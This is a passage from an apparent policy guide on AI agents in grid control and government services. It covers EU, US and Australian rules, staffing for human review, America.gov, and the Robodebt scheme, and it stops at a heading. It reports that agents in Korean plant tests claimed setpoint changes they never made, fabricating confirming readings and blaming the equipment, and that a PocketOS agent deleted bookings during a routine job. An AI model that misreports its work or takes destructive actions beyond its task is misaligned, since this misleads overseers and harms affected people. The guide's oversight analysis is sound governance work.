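Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change settings on a working plant at a Korean research institute. The plant uses commercial equipment to dry air for a test chamber. In each run, the agent had to bring the temperature or humidity into a target band by changing one setpoint, the value that the plant's ordinary controller is set to maintain. The conventional automation stayed in place beneath the agent.

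Every command went through a safety layer outside the model. It checked whether the agent could change that setpoint, whether the new value was within the permitted range, and whether a person had recently changed the plant's settings. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. If a command passed, the software wrote the new value, read it back from the plant and recorded the result.

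The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%, and the two failures began from conditions in which the target may have been out of reach. The safety layer rejected 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of those tried to change a setpoint that was off limits in that run, and the other ten exceeded a limit on the size of changes. The rejection rate overstates how badly the agents behaved, because the researchers had not told them which setpoint they could use and left them to learn it from the rejections. Most of the 15 commands also made engineering sense, since they fit the advice in the plant's own notes to adjust the two setpoints together.

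The agents controlled the plant more reliably than they reported on it. In at least four runs, an agent reported changes that it had never made. In one of these runs, the agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant. A supervisor who read only the agent's messages would have looked for a fault in working equipment. This is a strong reason to show the plant's own readings next to the agent's account on the control-room screen.

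Joo and Kim also tested how agents use what staff already know. Agents given a written description of the plant, including its known sensor faults, avoided the most tempting mistake in 80.2% of trials, compared with 60.5% without it. But when the lessons of past incidents were in a searchable journal, agents searched it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. Operators should therefore put important warnings directly into an agent's instructions.

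### How far the results carry over

A simulator gives the agent a correct and complete description of a grid, which control rooms don't always have. One humidity sensor in the Korean plant reads too high, and the staff know to ignore it. CAISO reports that in July 2026 it limited the output of the SunZia power project to 1,064 MW because of concerns about how its software modelled a protection scheme. That month it also issued an instruction to deal with calculations that would not converge for part of New Mexico and Texas. *RestoreBench* simulates a simpler version of that problem, in which the grid doesn't change between the agent's actions.

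Failures in simulation predict real performance better than successes do. An agent that mishandles a 57-bus grid with perfect data is unlikely to manage a real one with thousands of buses, unless its operator improves the model or the tools. Success in simulation justifies a trial in which the agent reads live data and makes recommendations that are not carried out automatically. Engineers can then compare its plans with what staff did. The test in a real plant adds some confidence about slow processes, since the plant's air took 15 minutes to an hour to reach the target, but it provides little evidence about a grid emergency that develops in seconds.

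*ADMITBench* (2026), a test of LLM advice for industrial plants, lists what any deployment would need beyond a good score, including a safety review of the particular site, validated models of the plant, staff training and approval by someone accountable. None of these transfers from one plant to another, so a vendor that has succeeded at one utility still needs all of them at the next.

### The case for automation and the case for caution

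According to Khuhro, Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told the Montreal conference that grid control-room staff face more data and more scenarios, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that checking maintenance requests is repetitive and time-consuming, and that even one error can be costly. Keeping everything manual also has risks, because tired people make mistakes.

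CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, says that AI holds "tremendous promise" for operational technology but that this promise "must be matched with vigilance" (Beard, 2025, *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*). CISA and its partners worry that AI could add to the burden it is supposed to relieve, because false alarms distract staff and can lead to further errors.

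Which side is right about workload depends on numbers that vendors rarely publish. In an invented example, 7 of 700 daily requests contain a serious conflict, and an agent catches 90% of the conflicts but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless requests. Reviewers would see about 41 flags a day, about six of them real, and the agent would miss roughly five conflicts a week. That could be a large improvement over reading all 700 requests in full, provided reviewers don't start dismissing flags because most are false. An operator can measure all of this with a read-only agent. Operators have far less chance to learn from mistakes once an agent controls breakers, so the regulators' caution is most convincing there.

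### What the EU AI Act requires

The principles are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will bind some of these systems. Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its recitals, which explain the Act's intentions, give water pressure monitoring as an example and exclude components used only for cyber security.

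An agent that summarises outage requests would probably fall outside this category, and the Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. An agent that operates breakers is harder to classify. Its failure could clearly endanger people, but the recitals describe safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, which might not describe an agent that runs the grid. An operator would be unwise to rely on this argument, since a court could well give more weight to the definition than to the recitals.

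Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cyber security. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance and does not need an outside body's approval first. The deployer, which this guide calls the operator, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

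A utility that turns a general-purpose agent into a safety component, or builds its own from an LLM, takes on the provider's duties in addition to its own. A small water company that assembles an agent from parts might therefore have obligations it expected its vendor to meet.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Utilities that buy agents before then can write the duties into their contracts. This would be sensible for equipment they expect to keep, because the Act is lenient toward many systems already in use when the duties begin, so the law alone may not force a vendor to bring an older agent up to standard.

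### North American grid reliability rules

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators make them mandatory. NERC wrote these standards for people and conventional software, but several would affect an agent.

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent able to open breakers would almost certainly qualify. The operator would then have to control electronic access to it and authorise changes to its software, which should include new versions of its model if that runs on the operator's own systems. An agent that only reads tomorrow's maintenance requests may fall outside the 15-minute test, although the standards also protect sensitive information about the grid. Khuhro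 says that OATI's data centres comply with the CIP standards, but the standards concern the protection of those systems, not whether Genie's advice is correct.

Other NERC standards concern who gives orders. Organisations that run the grid must staff their real-time positions with certified people, and NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. Discussing options does not count as an operating instruction. These rules easily accommodate an agent that recommends a switching plan to a certified person, but they have no obvious place for an agent that issues the command itself.

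NERC allows some automatic actions without a person's approval. *Remedial action schemes* disconnect generators or lines when particular conditions occur, and the reliability coordinator reviews each scheme before it enters service. This review is possible because the designers specify what triggers the scheme and what it then does. An LLM agent is useful when nobody has worked out these details in advance, so its operator would first have to limit it to a set of actions small enough to review.

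## Human review in US federal agencies

Limiting an agent to actions that people can review helps only if enough people are available to review them. US federal agencies must keep people involved in their most consequential uses of AI, but some agencies have lost staff who could do this work. In October 2026, two federal officials took different positions on whether human review was still practical.

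### The memorandum that binds agencies

The main rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21, which replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10. In it, OMB director Russell Vought told the heads of all federal agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to put safeguards on uses that could seriously affect people. The memorandum covers independent regulators but not national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk rules.

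M-25-21 still appears to be in force. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies how to apply it. On 29 September, President Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order leaves existing documents unchanged, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The order also starts work on a new legal definition, which could later change what the rules cover.

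The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on people's rights or privacy, health and safety, or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and critical government services. Effects on critical infrastructure and strategic assets, including sensitive government information, also count.

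Vought lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the agency's actions. The categories include safety-critical functions of infrastructure, decisions on benefits, and the hiring and firing of federal staff. An official who thinks a use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

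Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for every high-impact use. None of them is specific to agents, which complicate each one:

| Practice | What the agency must do | What an agent complicates |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect real conditions; if the code is unavailable, query the service and observe its output | Single queries don't show what an agent will do over 20 steps with live tools |
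| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects; get comments from an independent reviewer in the agency and a signature from whoever accepts the risk | A new tool or permission can make the assessment out of date |
| Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically, and look for changes in it or its use | An agent can do a lot of damage between reviews |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and manage its risks | Staff also need to know how to stop the agent and undo its work |
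| Human oversight | Provide oversight suitable for the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe | The agency has to work out for itself which actions need approval |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | The harmful step may be one that nobody recorded as a decision |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | People may not know that an agent was involved |

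Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must confirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt out where possible. Agencies should still apply the practices to pilots where practicable.

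### Where the rules fit agents badly

M-25-21 classifies AI by what an agency uses it for, but the harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. Suppose an agency uses a coding agent to clean up test software, and the agent also has access to the farm loan database. The agency would probably not label this use high-impact, because nobody bases loan decisions on the agent's output. None of the seven practices would then apply, even though the agent could delete the loan records. The PocketOS agent deleted car rental bookings in a similar way during a routine job.

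An agency could avoid this gap by reading the definition broadly, because it covers "actions" as well as decisions, and an agent's output is the basis for what the agent does. Vought also recognises that AI can create risk when it performs a background task or silently declines to act. But that passage explains how risks arise and doesn't extend the definition, so an agency short of time can ignore it.

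The pilot exemption also leaves more risk uncovered for agents than for most AI. An agency can pilot a system that predicts equipment failures alongside the old process without affecting it, but an agent in a pilot may send real emails and change real records. Limiting the number of users doesn't limit what each action can do. Since most uses in the 2025 inventory were still at the pilot stage or earlier, many agents could be exempt during their riskiest months.

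Agencies must also reassess a system after a "significant modification", a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. For an agent, this could be a new model version, a new tool or one extra permission. An agency that applied the definition faithfully might have to reassess an agent every month, and would need enough staff to do so.

### When human review takes a use out of the rules

Human review often determines whether agencies label an AI use high-impact, even though a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. In its memo of 27 August 2026, OPM concludes that AI generally isn't high-impact when it helps to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before a job offer or analyse hiring data. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant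 to help "overly cautious" agencies.

For OPM, whether a use of AI is high-impact depends on what the reviewer does. If an official independently examines the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's own judgement justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. But if officials approve the output without checking the underlying record, the use is high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. An agency must also assess its own workflow and document its conclusion.

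This distinction is sensible, but applying it eliminates much of the time savings expected from AI. Suppose a hiring official has 400 applications and needs six minutes to read each one, or 40 hours in all. With AI summaries that take a minute each, she finishes in under seven hours. But she hasn't checked the applications, so by OPM's test the agency must treat the use as high-impact. If she also reads all 400 applications, the summaries save her little or no time. An agency under pressure to hire quickly therefore has a reason to claim that its officials review applications independently when they read only the summaries.

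Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected to its treatment of applicant evaluations, because agencies may use AI to summarise candidates and make recommendations about them without following the minimum practices. He argued that such a system will strongly influence who gets the job. OPM and Anex-Ries agree that a high-impact label doesn't prohibit a use, which weakens the case for avoiding the label.

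### What the inventories show about compliance

Agencies labeled about 430 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory (about 12%) as high-impact. They put another 110 in a separate category for uses they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. FedScoop reports that several agencies altered their inventories around the April deadline, and that some of the changes removed the high-impact label.

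Some of these decisions may have been correct. NASA initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then assessed them and concluded that they did not meet the criteria. But Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, said many agencies had argued that AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, which she considers an extremely narrow test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test is easier to apply, though it would also cover many trivial uses, such as an agent that fetches a file before an official decides.

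Labeling a use high-impact doesn't guarantee that an agency will complete the required risk management before deploying it, either. In January 2026 the FBI disclosed nine deployed high-impact uses and had not completed the risk management for any of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, was among the agencies that missed the April deadline. The FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, says that an internal board reviews every use and handles testing. She also put the number of approved uses at 139, compared with 50 in the January inventory. One bureau's record doesn't show how common such early deployment is across the government.

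### What the Five Eyes guidance recommends on approval

M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight but doesn't specify when a person must approve an agent's action. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is more specific, but US agencies don't have to follow it.

The guidance recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it, and an agent confident in a wrong guess, as the PocketOS agent may have been, has no reason to stop. The guidance also recommends that agents refer uncertain cases to a person. These referrals should be in addition to the operator's list of actions that need approval, and the agent should not be able to remove anything from that list.

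The operator should prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior approval. The agencies also recommend approval or review wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. A reset may be easy to reverse on a test server but not on one that runs an emergency phone line, so the operator needs to rate each action's impact on the particular system.

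The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. This could save a lot of staff time, but the benefit depends on how much the agents' mistakes overlap. Two checking agents that each miss 10% of harmful actions will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but they could both miss nearly 10% if they use the same model and misread the same requests.

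Besides approval, the agencies recommend that people be able to watch and interrupt a task while it runs, and to audit and reverse it afterwards. They also recommend testing whether an agent can get around human review.

### The October 2026 disagreement

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington on 21 October that agencies can no longer keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026: *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, so agencies would have to let AI tools do the work and then report back.

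Rojas wants agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run without a person involved only if the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a buffer zone between its internal systems and the internet. The agency would continuously monitor its networks and tools, and its systems would check requests even from inside the network. He said USDA was still developing this approach and that vendors would have to improve their products.

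Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, supports keeping humans in the loop. He said AI already threatens security and could make established defences meaningless. He compared deploying it to giving a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Rojas has the stronger argument about resources. In March 2026, GAO warned that workforce cuts at the Internal Revenue Service had reduced the number of employees with the skills to develop and support AI tools, and that the agency had no workforce plan to close the gap, according to ExecutiveGov. But agencies also need employees with these skills for monitoring, so a shortage of them weakens Rojas's alternative too.

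Phogat's point about responsibility is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help an agency decide how many reviewers to hire or what they should review. The agency remains responsible for its AI agent's actions even if a tired employee approved each one in five seconds.

Having agents "report back" is the weakest part of Rojas's proposal. In the Korean plant tests, agents reported equipment changes they had never made. Monitoring therefore has to use records from the systems the agent acts on, as the Five Eyes agencies also recommend.

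M-25-21 also limits how far an agency could follow him. A high-impact use must have suitable human oversight, and a shortage of staff would justify a waiver only if the requirement unacceptably impeded critical operations. The memorandum allows automatic action in emergencies. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and cannot practically wait for approval, but most administrative work is less urgent.

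On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers AI agents. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it includes both human approval for consequential decisions and continuing monitoring, along with procedures for suspending a system and reversing its actions. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

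### How many reviewers an agent needs

Neither Rojas nor Phogat gave figures for the workload, so the ones here are illustrative. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a day. That would require about 13 full-time reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. If employees would have needed five minutes to do each action themselves, the agent saves 167 hours of work, and the review uses up 60% of that. Rojas is right that an understaffed agency can't do this for many agents.

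Reviewing only the riskiest 5% takes five hours, which one person can manage. But the agency first has to identify the right 100 actions. Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 actions are harmful, and a reviewer who takes three minutes over each action catches 80% of the harmful ones. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds catches only 20%:

| What people review | Hours a day | Harmful actions they see | Harmful actions that get through |
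|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, three minutes each | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Everything, 30 seconds each | 17 | 20 | 16 |
| The riskiest 5%, if sorting finds 90% of harmful actions | 5 | 18 | 5 or 6 |
| The riskiest 5%, if sorting finds half | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| A random 5% | 5 | 1 | 19 |

One careful reviewer does nearly as well as 13 if the actions are sorted well, but poor sorting lets half of the harmful actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. Careful review of a few well-chosen actions is still better than rushed review of everything. On these assumptions, selective review matches the rushed reviewers' results in less than a third of their time if the sorting finds just a quarter of the harmful actions.

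The agent shouldn't do the sorting, for the same reason that it shouldn't decide when to ask for approval. A separate program can sort actions by facts the agent can't alter, such as the type of action, the amount of money or whether data leaves the network. The program will miss some harmful actions that look ordinary, so the agency should also review a few of the actions it labels safe.

Monitoring takes staff too. A person watching 2,000 actions over an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each, too little to understand most of them, so software has to raise alerts. If it flags 2% of the actions and each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the 40 alerts take nearly seven hours. If the agent also runs at night and on weekends, covering one monitoring post takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40.

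### Whether reviewers notice errors

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and the real rate could be much lower. People tend to trust automated advice too readily, even in jobs where they have the information to correct it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared two groups doing a simulated flight task, one with a computer aid that was usually right and one without. The group without the aid did better at monitoring. People with the aid missed events it had not pointed out, and followed some of its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

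A person reviewing an AI agent's actions may make either kind of mistake, approving a harmful action because the agent gives a plausible reason for it or failing to notice that the agent left something out. An agency can't use the flight experiment to estimate how often its own reviewers will make these mistakes, because they have different training and a different task. Reviewers would probably do worse under time pressure.

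Approval rates reveal little about how carefully reviewers check an agent's requests. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. Very fast approvals are a better warning sign. If a review that should take three minutes is finished in four seconds, that suggests nobody checked the record. Under OPM's test, this could make a hiring tool count as high-impact.

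The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. An agency could add two harmful requests a day to the approval queue and use software to block them even if a reviewer approves them. After 30 working days, it would have 60 results. If the reviewers had caught 45, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 63% to 84%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, or the reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes.

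Reviewers may miss errors through no fault of their own, because they have too many requests, too little time or only the agent's summary to read. The approval screen should show which record the agent would change, what the change would be and whether anyone could undo it. Reviewers also need to be able to reject a request without having to explain a missed target to their manager.

### When approval, monitoring or sampling is enough

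Human approval is justified for actions that would do serious harm or be hard to undo, provided the reviewer has the time and information to refuse. An agency that can't supply such a reviewer should remove the agent's permission to perform the action. Rojas's "minimal privileges" are a good way to handle a staff shortage, because an agent without permission to delete records doesn't need anyone to approve its deletions. Removing the reviewer but leaving the permission would be much harder to defend.

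Monitoring can replace approval if somebody can stop the agent before the harm becomes permanent. An agency can often make time for this by delaying an action, such as holding an email for ten minutes or keeping deleted files for 30 days. It also needs automatic limits on the agent for when the person on duty is busy.

Random sampling suits actions whose errors are small and easy to correct. It measures how often the agent fails but prevents very few failures. If an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day fails once in every 1,000, and staff check 100 random actions a day, they need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. By then the agent will have made about 60 mistakes. This is tolerable if each mistake sends a help desk ticket to the wrong team, but not if each locks an employee out of the payroll system.

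One agent can need all three kinds of supervision. Suppose an agency's IT help desk agent sorts 1,600 tickets a day, installs approved software 380 times and requests 20 changes to employees' access rights. Staff check 80 of the sorted tickets at three minutes each, which takes four hours. Monitoring software pauses installations when too many fail, and a technician spends an hour on the alerts. Another employee spends six minutes on each access change before approving or refusing it, which adds two hours. The total is seven hours a day, or about one full-time job instead of the 13 needed to check every action. This arrangement is safe only if the agent's account can't change access rights without that employee's approval.

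## Agents that handle citizens' claims and applications

Agents that handle claims and applications affect people outside the agency, whereas IT help desk agents mostly affect its own staff. Claimants and applicants may soon have agents of their own. Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, told a conference in November 2026 that she had used one after spending months trying to recover taxes that the District of Columbia had wrongly withheld. According to MeriTalk, the agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill to prove her address, then requested the bill, uploaded it and phoned the city to follow up. She did not yet know whether the refund would arrive.

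That agent worked for Gleason, so it should get her every dollar the law allows. If the city used an agent to check her utility bill, that agent would work for the city and should pay valid claims and reject invalid ones. Gleason decides what her agent can see and do, and she may have to answer for a false statement it makes in her name. The city exercises legal power over her, so it owes her a lawful decision, the reasons for it and a way to appeal.

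A government assistant that fills in applications acts for the applicant, but the government runs it, and their interests can conflict. Suppose a form allows two lawful ways to report irregular income, and one leads to a larger benefit. An applicant would want to know which one the assistant will choose.

### What America.gov does so far

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entry point to federal services. Visitors ask a question in plain language, and the site answers using roughly 29,000 government websites and directs them to the right one, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Visitors did not need to log in at launch, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform*. They still had to apply for services elsewhere, so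 the site was a chatbot and not yet an agent.

An executive order requires agencies to connect online services that have more than 100,000 users in any 12-month period, with exceptions for tax filing and some national security services, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026). Gleason said the next steps are a login, the ability to do work for users, and a dashboard that shows their progress.

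Officials have given different dates for moving services onto America.gov. The White House expected passport renewal and Medicare enrolment to move there later in 2026, while Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said people would be able to continue processes on the site in 2027. Mary Bati of the National Design Studio, which launched the site, expects online passport applications to start in December 2026 and to open to most Americans by the end of 2027, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?*. In November, *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants* (Dille, 2026) reported that the pilot would be accessible through America.gov. Bati says the site will only be a "doorway" and that the State Department will still decide who gets a passport.

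The early results cover answers to questions, not completed applications. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered some of 37 questions correctly and others incorrectly. On launch day, it used official assessments to answer a question about fraud in the 2020 election. According to NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*, it declined to answer the same question a day later, and the White House did not explain why.

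Answers that change are a bigger problem when nobody keeps a record of them. America.gov promises not to retain people's messages, which protects their privacy. But if it tells a claimant that she has 90 days to appeal when she has 60, she can't prove what it told her unless she saved the page. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* points out that the site has not explained how its privacy promises fit with tasks that need personal data. An assistant that submits applications will need to keep some record of what it submitted, and the applicant should be able to see it.

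### Two projects on GOV.UK

The UK government has a chatbot in use and a separate agent in development. The chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions from the government's published guidance and has been officially available in the GOV.UK app since 14 May 2026. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after a soft launch on 26 March, and that it performed at the same level as in an earlier pilot.

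This was a small start, at roughly 300 questions a day without publicity. Some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. Usage figures can't show whether users got the right answer or had to phone anyway.

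The agent is meant to help job seekers with career advice, training and finding work. The government announced in January 2026 that it would build the agent with Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, described the agent as optional, with a pilot expected later that year. According to The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs*, users will control their data and can opt out at any time, and the government should eventually be able to run the system itself. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reports that the project will follow a "scan, pilot, scale" approach, with a limited rollout before wider use. These are all plans, so GOV.UK Chat's results shouldn't count as evidence for the agent.

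Career advice is a sensible place to start, because a job seeker can ignore a bad suggestion. The risk would rise sharply if the same agent also reported to a benefits office on whether she had looked for work. She could then lose her benefit because of something she confided to the agent, and she would have little real choice about using it if refusing looked uncooperative.

### The case for moving quickly

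Supporters of rapid adoption start by arguing that existing services waste people's time. The White House estimates that Americans spend 10 billion hours a year on federal paperwork, or about 30 hours per resident. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, says that navigating government has felt like a full-time job. Gleason judges a service by whether its chatbot gets a valid refund processed or only answers questions about refunds.

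Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argued with Manuel Kilian and other colleagues in *Agentic State* (May 2025) that agents will change how governments carry out most of their functions, from public services to procurement. They describe the paper as a starting point and want governments to experiment and learn together. Kilian, who runs a government technology centre in Berlin, told the World Economic Forum (2026) that governments can now "move from automating individual tasks to delivering entire outcomes". The Forum therefore recommends organising agents around whole processes that cross departments, such as issuing permits or assessing eligibility.

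In a hypothetical case, a building permit needs three hours of work but takes six weeks because it waits in a queue at each of four offices. Halving the work at one office would save the applicant almost no time. An agent that moves the application between offices and requests any missing drawing on the first day could save weeks. On this view, delaying the use of agents until safeguards are perfect harms everyone in the queue, and risk assessments rarely include that harm.

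In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The government expects lower costs and faster services. It has since approved a first list of services and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). Its first four agents cover procurement, tax auditing, "customer happiness" and technical support (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects*). Two government bodies have set a target of 75% (Middle East AI News, *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*).

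The plan includes phases and continuous assessment, much like the staged deployment that the Five Eyes agencies recommend. But the government will also assess ministers on how fast they adopt agents, so a minister who moves a faulty agent back a stage would damage her own record. The target is also hard to interpret, because an agent that sends appointment reminders and one that audits taxes might each count as one converted service.

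The OECD working group on agents in government, made up of officials from several countries, agrees that agents could bring real value to public services, but thinks the technology is developing faster than its governance. The group wants to establish what governing with agents should look like in practice, and how governments can keep AI safe, secure and trustworthy when it acts on their behalf. Courts and legislatures have already had to deal with part of the second question, because governments were letting machines act for them long before LLMs.

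### Whether a letter is a decision

When an agency refuses a claim, the claimant needs to know who decided, what law allowed it, why, and how to appeal. These questions only make sense if somebody made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court found that an official letter didn't amount to a decision.

Pintarich owed tax and interest on it. In December 2014, after discussing the debt with a tax official, he received a letter saying the tax office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office later told him that he still owed the interest. The official had entered information into a system that generated the letter from a template, and had not checked the letter before it went out.

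Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process by which someone reaches a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had concluded that Pintarich could stop paying interest, so the tax office had made no decision that could bind it.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote, because agencies now make some decisions without human mental input. He thought it would undermine public administration if an agency could disown a letter that any reader would take to be its decision. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

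The majority regarded the facts as unusual, and the case can be read narrowly, as one about a careless letter. But AI agents could make such situations common. Suppose a benefits agent tells a claimant that she will receive $900 a month, and she signs a lease relying on that. If no official considered her claim and no law authorises the agent to decide it, the agency could use the majority's reasoning to argue that it never granted the benefit. If the agent instead sends a refusal, she may have nothing to appeal against until she forces the agency to make a real decision.

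Legislation can close this gap. Australian social security law treats a decision by a computer program under the department's control as a decision by the department's secretary. A claimant then knows whose decision it is. But such a law doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the decision, and Australia's was in force throughout the Robodebt scheme.

### How responsibility disappeared in Robodebt

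Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It began in 2015 and used arithmetic and fixed rules, not AI. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for a whole year or a longer period of employment. The system spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, the system calculated a debt.

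Averaging fails for anyone with uneven work. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, correctly reports zero income and claims $600 a fortnight. Her annual income is $26,000, so her average is $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, the system calculates that it overpaid her by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for $5,200 that she doesn't owe.

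In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement over about $1.76 billion in debts that the government had unlawfully claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had already collected about $751 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

None of the four questions had a good answer. The secretary was formally responsible, but one department set policy and another ran the scheme, and officials in each could rely on the other. Front-line staff relied on the system's figures. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not support using averaging this way, but the scheme went ahead. The reason given to recipients was a calculation that many of them could not follow, and they had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

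People could appeal, but each appeal could correct only one debt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge his rulings but kept using the method. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other recipients had no easy way to learn of his rulings. The government didn't concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until a Federal Court case in 2019.

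An AI agent might have done better than Robodebt, for example by asking the student for her payslips. But if the agency had told it to average income, an accuracy test would not have revealed the fault, because the agent's answers would have matched the agency's unlawful calculation. Someone therefore has to confirm that the law supports the rule before anyone tests how well the agent applies it. An agent can also write fluent explanations that have little to do with how each debt arose, much as the PocketOS agent wrote a persuasive apology.

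### Canada's impact levels

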